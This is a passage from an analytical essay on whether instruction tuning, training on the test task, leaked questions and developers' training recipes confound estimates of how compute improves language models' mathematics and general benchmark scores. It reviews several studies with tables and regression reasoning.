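The last column shows the gain in mathematics that the published weights imply. It is the change in the instruction-following factor, calculated from the changes in all six scores, multiplied by that factor's weight on mathematics. For Llama-3-8B, the factor rises by about 35 points, so the implied gain is about 9 (35 × 0.27).

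| Base model | IFEval | MATH Level 5 | MATH gain implied by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.28 | 11 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 11 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.13 → 0.12 | – |

Both Qwen models gained in mathematics, but less than half as much as the weights imply. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B improved far more on IFEval but gained nothing in mathematics. The blog post lists Llama-3-8B among the models that gained, which doesn't match the paper's table.

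The causal model could still be correct despite this result if the IFEval scores exaggerate how much instruction following improved. They probably do, because the models apparently trained on the benchmark's own prompts. But then the experiment is also a weak test of the arrow. It has no comparison group that trained on 500 examples of something else, so any short round of fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers might have had the same effect on Qwen. Qwen2.5-14B's 3-point gain is also small enough that the choice of test problems could explain much of it.

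As further evidence, Jin and colleagues use the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models, excluding those specialised in mathematics. Their average MATH scores are 0.33 for models tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, 0.55 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.11 for Llama-3-8B and 0.17 for Gemma-2-9B, each higher than the base model's score. But general instruction data often includes worked mathematics problems, so these gains could come entirely from practice in mathematics rather than from instruction following.

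### Format or reasoning?

A better MATH score after instruction tuning may only mean that the model has learned to present its answers in the format the grader requires. In the leaderboard forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed asked why that model did so much worse on MATH than its base model. Leaderboard staff replied that the model wasn't using the sentence that the leaderboard's original grader looked for.

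In that case, instruction tuning had lowered the score by changing the format. Fine-tuning on IFEval could raise the score by changing the format, since IFEval rewards exact compliance with requests about form. Jin and colleagues accept that some of the gains may reflect instruction following and not better mathematical reasoning. Regrading the answers from before and after fine-tuning with a program that accepts any correct form would test this. If the gain for Qwen2.5-7B disappeared, the apparent effect of instruction following on mathematics would mostly be an effect on whether the grader accepts correct answers.

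Studies with other graders suggest that format explains only part of the gain, but that much of the gain still isn't new ability. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to each question before and after post-training. They counted how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, correcting for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Instruction tuning turned many wrong mathematics answers into right ones. They think this probably reflects better elicitation, meaning that the model could already solve the problems but needed a carefully written prompt.

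*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On mathematics benchmarks, the advantage of instruction-tuned models depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. The advantage was substantial for small models but mixed and often marginal for large ones. If worked examples can replace some of the instruction tuning, the part of the advantage they account for was probably not a gain in mathematical reasoning.

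### Fine-tuning damage and pretraining gains

T might not apply to pretraining even if it is correct for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can easily damage a model's general reasoning, but improving it this way seems hard. Even training on BBH itself barely raised BBH scores, and Jin and colleagues report that scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro vary much less once the badly tuned models are removed. Much of the variation behind T therefore seems to come from models that lost general capability.

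A model that can no longer follow a line of reasoning will also fail at mathematics, but this doesn't show that improving an intact model's reasoning would improve its mathematics. The data mostly cover losses of reasoning ability, not the improvements that compute is supposed to produce.

The base models' own scores, which HCA did not use to estimate the weights, allow a rough check. The published formula for the general factor gives a rise of about 8.6 points from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B. Multiplying this by the total effects for the two models, 0.98 and 0.70, predicts a MATH gain of 6 to 8.5 points, and the actual gain is 6.

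From Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-7B, the general factor rises by about 10.4 points, which predicts a gain of 8 to 10 points on MATH, but the actual difference is 18. These figures use raw scores, and the leaderboard's normalised scale would probably make the predictions somewhat larger. The within-base effect therefore predicts the difference between two sizes of one family reasonably well, but predicts differences between developers poorly. The within-family result is a single comparison, and it would look the same if a larger network improved reasoning and mathematics separately.

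### Routes that bypass general capability

Compute can also improve mathematics directly, because a longer training run usually includes more mathematical text. If compute acted on mathematics only through general capability, the effect of tokens relative to parameters would be the same for mathematics as for general capability. In Cai and colleagues' estimated slopes, a given percentage increase in tokens affects mathematics 1.8 times as much as the same increase in parameters, but affects BBH only 0.7 times as much. The difference between these ratios is a little over two standard errors if the errors in the slopes are uncorrelated.

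With BBH as the measure of general capability, this suggests that training on more text also improves mathematics in some way other than through general capability, unless the slope for tokens partly reflects better mathematical data.

Extra pretraining compute can have quite different effects on general and specialised capability when it is used to train on specialised text. Harmon and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, which the Qwen team made by further training general base models on mathematics and code. Gains in the specialised subject rarely improved other tasks. The models also got some questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly, and the mathematical models did so significantly more often. Some of these errors came from weaker instruction following, such as adding code to the answer to a history question, so the models may not have lost the underlying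 knowledge.

This extra compute went into a deliberately narrow mix of text, so it is weak evidence about a larger run on the original mix. It does show that d can be large. A developer can therefore improve mathematics without waiting for gains in general capability to carry over, and can't count on that carryover when spending extra compute on text with little mathematics in it.

### Does mathematics improve other capabilities?

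HCA places mathematics last in its causal order, so improving it alone should leave general reasoning and instruction following unchanged. Experiments that train models only on mathematics come closest to testing this. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems by several methods. They made two versions by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only solutions with correct final answers. Qwen3-32B wrote one set of solutions in its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering, and the other set without it. Another version was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers.

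| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned on thinking solutions | Fine-tuned on other solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

GPQA scores rose by 6 to 15 points in every case, although the models had trained only on mathematics. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, GPQA contributes to the general factor, which comes first in the order. The result therefore suggests that mathematical training improves general capability, or that it improves something both tests require, such as working through a problem in steps. The base model may also have been poor at giving answers in a format that could be scored, which any of these methods would improve.

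The IFEval results are equally hard to reconcile with a simple cascade, because a model's mathematics can improve a lot while its instruction following gets much worse. Supervised fine-tuning raised MATH-500 scores by 17 to 25 points but lowered instruction following by about 27. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics slightly more and left instruction following almost unchanged.

These results don't strictly refute the order, because training on mathematics problems can change more than mathematical ability. Jin and colleagues point out that it often damages other abilities, and in their model it would act on several sources at once. But if no practical form of training changes only mathematical ability, it is hard to say what observation would show that mathematics comes last.

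Whether gains in mathematics transfer to other capabilities may depend more on how a model learns than on the subject. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved elsewhere, though gains transferred better with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. The later ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds experiments that trace the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself. Such training transferred better whether or not it used reinforcement learning. The same gain in mathematics can therefore come with a gain or a loss in other capabilities, which a single fixed weight between two capabilities cannot represent.

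## Release date and training on the test task

Qwen3-14B-Base gained up to 15 points on a science test after training only on mathematics, perhaps because it had learned to work through a problem and present an answer. Developers can also include this kind of practice in pretraining, and several began to do so around the end of 2023. Newer models may therefore score higher than older ones trained with the same compute without being much more capable.

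In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's text to look more like question answering, and Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing candidates on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps the top 10% of the text. None of these practices requires the test questions themselves, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider them cheating.

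### The gap between older and newer models

Their study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is compute, r is the accuracy from guessing, and cₑ is the log compute at which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is how much more accurate the newer models are at equal compute.

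They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they were about 600,000 mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before | Size of gap after | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.943 | 0.989 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.901 | 0.958 |

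Neither remaining gap is statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance accuracy to well above it. Several newer models, including Llama-3-8B, got worse with the standard learning rate, so the researchers gave those models a rate ten times lower. Poor settings for the newer models could hide a real lead over the older ones. To check for this on MMLU, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' rates unchanged. The newer models' lead changed by only one point, from −0.5 to +0.5.

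The tie between newer and older models is less certain in mathematics. In a separate calculation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that the newer models' advantage from everything except test-task training is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is compatible with a real improvement of 5 or 6 points.

Release date is only a proxy for how developers trained their models. The researchers also grouped models by training language instead of release date. Models trained on English and Chinese text scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. Giving all the models the same fine-tuning removed these gaps too.

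### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the newer models' lead, the same practice should raise older models' scores by a similar amount. One pass over the fine-tuning data raised them by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. In a separate check, the researchers fine-tuned older models on 64,000 examples and tested whether a classifier given only compute and scores could tell them from newer ones. It was right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

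Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of the tests. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to the cloze format cut the lead from about 7 points to less than 1.

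Newer models therefore seem to be better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more. Leaked questions are unlikely to be the main explanation, since memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

### Why GSM8K changed more than MMLU

The lead is smaller on MMLU than on GSM8K partly because MMLU has a narrower range of scores above chance. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a lead of 7.3 points is nearly 10% of the remaining range, which is still only half the lead on GSM8K.

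The rest probably depends on what a model can learn from practice. Practice for MMLU can help a model choose among lettered options, but the model has to learn most of the facts in pretraining. GSM8K requires worked solutions, so a model can learn methods of solving problems from practice as well as the format. Some of the GSM8K gap may therefore be real mathematical learning. The cloze test separates knowledge from familiarity with the format for MMLU, but no change of format does the same for GSM8K. The models also practiced on more mathematics (about 200 million tokens) than multiple choice (about 30 million).

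But the newer benchmarks don't show that mathematics is always distorted more. The table includes each gap as a share of the difference between the best and worst models:

| Benchmark | Lead before (points) | Size of gap after (points) | Lead before, as share of score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | 15% |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | 14% |
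| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | 12% |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 10% |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10% |

By this measure, MATH Level 5 was among the least affected, and fine-tuning removed only about a fifth of the newer models' lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice problems were too unlike MATH, which has far more formatted equations. A similar explanation works for MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, while most practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. They report no equivalent check for MATH, so newer models may lead there because they learned more advanced mathematics.

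A large effect of practice on GSM8K can distort comparisons between compute's effects on general and mathematical capability. The sizes and token counts in the study imply that newer models typically used about three times as much compute as older ones. For each tenfold increase in compute, the share of newer models rises by about 19 percentage points. A straight line fitted without release date would overstate the gain from ten times the compute by roughly

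0.19 × θ

or 1.4 points on MMLU and 3.7 on GSM8K. Compute would appear to help mathematics by an extra 2.3 points relative to MMLU, purely because of when developers trained the models.

Practice also affects how closely scores follow compute. The equation leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained on GSM8K and 6% on MMLU before fine-tuning, compared with 4% and 1% afterwards. Since the equation already includes release date, much of the improvement probably comes from removing differences in practice among models of the same period. Such differences could also partly explain Jin and colleagues' weaker fit for mathematics, which was already poor evidence that compute has a weaker effect there.

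### Confounder or mediator?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume a causal graph with these arrows:

- Release date → compute, test-task training and score
- Compute → test-task training and score
- Test-task training → score

Release date confounds the effect of compute because later developers used more compute and also trained their models more on the test task. Adjusting for release date removes this confounding if the causal graph is right and the adjustment is fine enough. Only splitting models into those released before and after November 2023 is crude, and it can't remove differences between developers who trained models at the same time.

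Test-task training lies on that confounding path, but it is also a mediator if a larger training run takes in more text that resembles the tests. A simplified version of their equations shows the difference:

T = β log C + φN

A = α log C + ψN + γT

T is the amount of training on the test task. At a fixed release date, raising log C by one unit changes the score by α + γβ. Fine-tuning every model until T is equal leaves only α. A developer can use α + γβ to estimate what a longer run would achieve, including any extra practice it brings. The coefficient α measures what compute adds beyond practice.

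The researchers use the equations to study release date rather than compute. They estimate that newer models gained 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K through test-task training (γφ), and they found no significant direct effect (ψ). They don't report how much of compute's effect passes through test-task training. Their approach also requires fine-tuning to reach saturation, the point where more training on the task adds nothing and a model's head start no longer affects its score. The older models caught up after fine-tuning, which suggests that they reached saturation, at least on MMLU and GSM8K.

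The simplified equations leave out an interaction between compute and practice on the test task. After practice, compute can have a visible effect on scores that doesn't appear when models are tested directly. Among older models, MMLU scores start to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly the compute of Pythia-6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, they start to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, close to the compute of Pythia-410M. On GSM8K, 320,000 practice examples lower the starting point from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

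Between those levels, more compute doesn't seem to raise scores until the models have had some training on the test task. Giving every model the same fine-tuning can therefore increase the estimated effect of compute, even though it removes the part of the effect that comes from differences in such training.

### Capability or adaptability?

König and colleagues object that giving every model the same fine-tuning changes the research question from how pretraining affects capability to how well each model adapts to the test task. They call this a threat to construct validity.

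The objection is strongest for GSM8K. Suppose a newer model learned arithmetic reasoning during pretraining and an older one learned it from the 600,000 practice problems. They would score the same after fine-tuning, even though the newer model was much better at mathematics when its pretraining ended.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that people rarely use base models without adapting them, and that scores before adaptation may not predict scores afterwards. They also think nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task, so it is fairer to give every model the same preparation.

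Fine-tuning changes how the model families compare. Before it, Qwen1.5 beats Llama-2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model scores no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families follow similar trends. By Ruan and colleagues' method, a Llama-2 model would need about three times Qwen1.5-7B's compute to match it on GSM8K. Much of Qwen's apparent efficiency may have come from training on the test task, which is still useful to someone who wants a model that works without further training.

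In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training data, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

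After fine-tuning, average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of 0.55 before fine-tuning and agreed with each other no better than with other subjects. Their τ then rose to 0.84, higher than their average τ with any other subject, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.77. Equal preparation may have revealed a mathematical capability that differences in practice had hidden, although this is only one pair of benchmarks.

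The first principal component's share of the variance also rose, from 70% to 86%, and models with more compute tended to score higher on it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt conclude that a single factor dominates a model's potential and that the other components may reflect exposure to particular tasks. If they are right, the "reasoning" and "programming" components found by Ruan and colleagues may partly measure how well models were prepared for the test tasks.

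The choice of benchmarks weakens this conclusion. Most are multiple-choice, and the researchers left out six where fine-tuning had odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Rankings might have continued to differ on those six.

The paper also partly answers the objection about adaptability. The researchers measured how well each base model predicted text from 2025, before any fine-tuning. The resulting ranking agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (average τ = 0.78), so adaptability seems to depend on what a model learned in pretraining. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and model size alone would produce much of this agreement.

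Equal preparation is also hard to define for mathematics. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the fine-tuning dataset.

One proposal is to use reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions instead. After one example with a known answer, the model is rewarded for answers that match the majority of its own attempts. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored 27 points higher than their base model on average, but this lead almost disappeared once all the models had this training. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage, so some post-training seems to add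 mathematical ability that practice on the test task can't easily supply.

### Leaked test questions

Test-task training prepares a model for a type of question, while leakage exposes it to the actual test questions. Using a new or restricted benchmark protects against leakage, but models may still have trained on that type of question. GPQA's developers restrict access to its questions, and MuSR was still new when the leaderboard adopted it. Newer models scored higher than older ones on both benchmarks until every model received the same test-task training.

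Leaked test questions could bias estimates of compute's effect even if every model was trained on the same ones. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so part of the rise in scores with compute would come from memorised answers.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of leakage by controlling which answers each model was trained on. The experiment has 2,048 groups of small database and Python tasks, in which a model must choose one of four values. The correct value is arbitrary and appears only in a private record, so a model can't work it out. For each model and each kind of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of additional weights), each on the records for a different half of the tasks. Comparing the two adapters on the same task shows how much training on that task's record helped.

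Accuracy was about 25% without the record, the same as guessing, and rose by 3.2 to 10.7 points with it across two models and two kinds of task. The gains were 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed their structure. Rewording a benchmark therefore may not remove the benefit of leakage.

These numbers can't be used to correct MATH scores. A capable model can solve some mathematics problems it hasn't seen, while Singh's tasks are impossible without the record. The adapters were also trained on the information for each task 64 times. The larger model, Gemma 4 31B, gained more than Mistral 7B on database tasks but less on Python tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that leakage helps larger models more.

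Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for leakage in existing models with a test based on AIME 2025. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on its questions, while every model in the comparison came out after MATH-500. They fitted

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γ · Late + ε

where logit converts a score to log-odds, and Late is 1 for models released after that date. If AIME questions had leaked, later models should score higher on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make γ positive.

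Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), which does not rule out modest leakage. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a model that solves half of such problems would have a standard error of about 9 points on a single attempt, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

A significant result wouldn't have proved leakage either, because practice on other competition problems could raise AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores. If practice instead raised both scores along the fitted line, γ would stay at zero, so the test can't show whether such practice contributed to the rising mathematics boundary.

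## Developers and training recipes as confounders

Training recipes differ in more than practice on the test task. If developers with more compute also have recipes that are better in other ways, a regression that omits the recipe counts some of the recipe's benefit as an effect of compute.

### How an omitted variable biases the estimate

Suppose a model's score Y depends on log compute and on the quality of its recipe, Q:

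Y = β log C + γQ + ε

An analyst who can't observe Q has to regress Y on log C alone. In a large sample, the slope tends towards

b = β + γδ, with δ = Cov(log C, Q) / Var(log C)

Here δ is the slope from regressing recipe quality on log compute. The bias, γδ, is positive if developers with more compute have better recipes and negative if they have worse ones. The bias can also differ between subjects. If better data helps mathematics more than general knowledge, γ is larger for mathematics, and omitting data quality exaggerates compute's effect more for mathematics.

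In the following example, all the numbers are invented. Ten times the compute adds 6 points, and developer B's recipe adds another 8.

| Developer | Compute (FLOPs) | Points from recipe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²² | 0 | 10 |
| A | 10²³ | 0 | 16 |
| B | 10²⁴ | 8 | 30 |
| B | 10²⁵ | 8 | 36 |

A line fitted to all four models rises by 9.2 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute contributes 6 of those points. The other 3.2 are bias, which arises entirely because the points from the recipe also rise with compute.

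Developer fixed effects give each developer its own starting level, so the slope comes only from comparing models by the same developer. Here they recover the correct slope of 6 points, but they use only a fifth of the variation in log compute because the rest is between developers A and B.

### Developer effects across 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a regression of this kind to 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025:

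logit(y) = a + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + ε

The outcome y is the MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing. The period term has three values, each covering nine months to a year. The developer term has a separate value for each of ten major companies, and one each for small, medium and large "other" developers. Most of the data comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but the scores for closed models come from other sources. The data excludes models that reason at length before answering, because their training compute doesn't include the compute they use while answering.

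With these adjustments, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79 (standard error 0.19). That would take a model from 30% correct to about 49%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% of the variation in scores to compute and 14–18% to developers. Almost half (47%) is specific to individual models. These are Shapley shares, which measure how much R² rises when a variable enters the regression, averaged over every order in which the variables could enter. When compute and developer overlap, this procedure splits the credit between them regardless of which one is responsible. If B's recipe added nothing in the invented example, the scores would be 10, 16, 22 and 28. Compute would explain every difference, yet the developers' Shapley share would still be 40%. The 32% therefore doesn't estimate how much of the variation compute causes.

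The developer terms also adjust for less than they seem to. Only 122 of the 809 models belong to the ten major companies, and the other 687 share three terms. The dataset's 770 leaderboard entries descend from 211 base models, so many of the 687 are probably versions of models such as Llama and Qwen that other people fine-tuned. For those models, the developer term would describe whoever did the fine-tuning, so it would not adjust for differences between Llama's and Qwen's pretraining data.

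Results for the major companies alone avoid this problem:

| Models | Number | Rise in log-odds from ten times the compute | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Major developers, lower half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.24 |
| Major developers, upper half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The estimate for major developers is close to the estimate for all developers, which is reassuring. However, the coefficient for the higher-compute half is less than 50% of the coefficient for the lower-compute half. Compute may have diminishing returns even on the log-odds scale, or confounding may differ between the two halves.

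### At the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while recipes matter much more for small, efficient models. These percentages are shares of a log-odds level, and such shares are hard to interpret because zero log-odds is just a score of 50%. Changes between models are easier to interpret, and the table breaks down two of them in log-odds. The first column covers the rise in the best model's score from 30.2% to 84.6%, and the second compares the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15%.

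| Source of the change | Llama-2-70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Release period | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the estimated contribution of compute exceeds the whole gain. This result depends on an outside estimate of 10²⁷·⁶ FLOPs for GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI hasn't published, and on the coefficient of 0.79 for the largest models. With the coefficient for the upper half of major developers' models, 0.47, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 1.7. GPT-4.5's large negative entry is consistent with either the coefficient or the compute estimate being too high.

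As a check, Mertens and colleagues dropped the closed models with estimated compute, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best remaining model. Compute then contributed 1.5. But their compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10²⁵·⁸ FLOPs, corresponds to all 671 billion of its parameters, and the model uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those 37 billion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which reduces compute's contribution to about 0.5 at the same coefficient. The scores of DeepSeek-V3 and the model it is compared with imply a total gain of 1.8, so compute would no longer explain most of it.

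Below the frontier, the compute needed to score at least 15% fell 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOPs. The analysis attributes this drop about equally to developers and general progress. However, the lower figure comes from Minitron-4B, which Nvidia made by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model it had already trained. The figure includes only the training after pruning, so much of the apparent drop comes from leaving out the compute Nvidia used to train the larger model.

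The developer terms have the same weakness. Mertens and colleagues convert each one into a multiple of compute:

M = 10^(developer term / β)

Microsoft's term is 1.41, so M is 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 60. By this measure, a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score. Microsoft's models include the Phi series, and 6ND leaves out the compute used to generate their synthetic training text. The multiple is also very sensitive to β, and would be about 25 if β were 1.0.

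The same analysis of 785 models on MATH Level 5 gives similar results at the frontier, where compute's share is 73–75%. Recipes seem to matter more in mathematics. General progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. After adjustment for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency in mathematics used compute 186 times as effectively as those at the 10th percentile, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. If those developers also had more compute, the bias would be larger for mathematics too.

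### Recording the recipe instead of the developer

A developer's name is a crude proxy for its training recipe. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the recipes of 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. These covered architectural details, such as the number of layers and the method of encoding word order, and the shares of pretraining text from the web, code, books, reference works and academic sources.

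Many developers don't publish the shares of web text, books and other sources in their training data. To estimate these shares, Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages without a prompt and used another language model to classify them. For models with public training data, the estimates correlated strongly with the true share of web text (0.92) but weakly with the true share of books (0.37).

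They then predicted benchmark scores with decision trees, starting from parameters and tokens alone and adding whichever feature reduced the error most. The errors are averages in percentage points, except for MathQA, where they are errors in a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the right answers.

| Benchmark | Error from parameters and tokens | Error with added features | Data features added |
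|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.04 | 5.10 | Shares of reference works and books; variation in how educational the model's own text is |
| MathQA | 2.83 | 2.75 | Share of books |
| MMLU, five examples in the prompt | 3.97 | 3.54 | Share of academic text; how educational the model's own text is |
| MMLU, no examples | 4.76 | 4.10 | Share of code |
| ARC Challenge | 4.36 | 3.67 | Share of code; question words in the model's own text |
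| HellaSwag | 3.93 | 3.18 | Shares of code, reference works and academic text |

Books and reference works helped to predict mathematics scores, while code and academic text appeared more often for the general benchmarks. I put little weight on these lists, because the two versions of MMLU contain the same questions but share no added feature, even an architectural one. The procedure also chose features by their errors on the same 92 models, which makes the improvements look somewhat larger than they would be for new models.

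The recorded features don't include the share of mathematical text, the most obvious data choice for mathematics. Liu and colleagues also left out the harder MATH problems because few base models could solve any. The work therefore provides little evidence about the data differences that could explain the gap between Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

To test the effect of code, they trained models with 460 million parameters on mixes with 10–30% code. The models' error in predicting GSM8K solutions stayed between 2.293 and 2.300, while their error on programming solutions fell from 1.53 with 10% code to 1.33 with 25%. The runs were short, at 10 billion tokens, so they can't rule out an effect of code on mathematics in larger models.

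Parameters and tokens account for most of the reduction in prediction error. Guessing the median GSM8K score gives an error of 15.65 points. Using parameters and tokens reduces it to 6.04, and adding the other features reduces it to 5.10. But parameters and tokens are added first, so this comparison attributes to them any predictive power they share with the training recipe. If larger models also had better data, the drop to 6.04 would include the benefit of that data.

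Better prediction suggests that recipes are related to scores among models of equal scale (γ), but it doesn't show how recipes vary with compute (δ), which also affects the size of the omitted-variable bias. Liu and colleagues don't estimate the effect of compute with and without the recorded features, and they say that causal claims would need experiments.

### When developers choose compute after testing their algorithms

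Recipes and compute can be related even among equally wealthy laboratories, because a laboratory often decides how much compute to use after testing its methods in small runs. Economists call such a choice endogenous, because it depends on the recipe, which also affects capability.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) works out the consequences for an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 paper used over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Its equation lets algorithms improve with time but treats all laboratories in the same year as equally good.

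To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill considers only the amount of training text, D:

ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year · t − βε

L is the loss, t is the year, and ε measures how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than the trend. An analyst who leaves out ε gets, in a large sample,

β̂ = β(1 + Cov(ln D, ε) / V)

where V is the variation in ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. This is the omitted-variable formula again, with an adjustment for time.

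The bias could go either way. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more text, the estimated benefit of text is too large, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too small. But a laboratory with better algorithms may be able to beat its competitors without a huge training run, while a weaker one makes up the difference with scale. In that case, the observational estimate understates the effect of scale. A comment on the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives Llama-3.1-405B and Grok 3 as examples of models whose developers used scale to make up for weaker algorithms.

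Whitfill finds some evidence that selection bias in estimates of β is negative. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, their estimate of algorithmic progress would be about nine times too high.

But selection would have to be remarkably strong to turn 0.37 into 0.04. Under the formula, Cov(ln D, ε)/V would have to be about −0.89. Laboratories that used ten times as much text as others in the same year would then have algorithms that used it nearly eight times less efficiently. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

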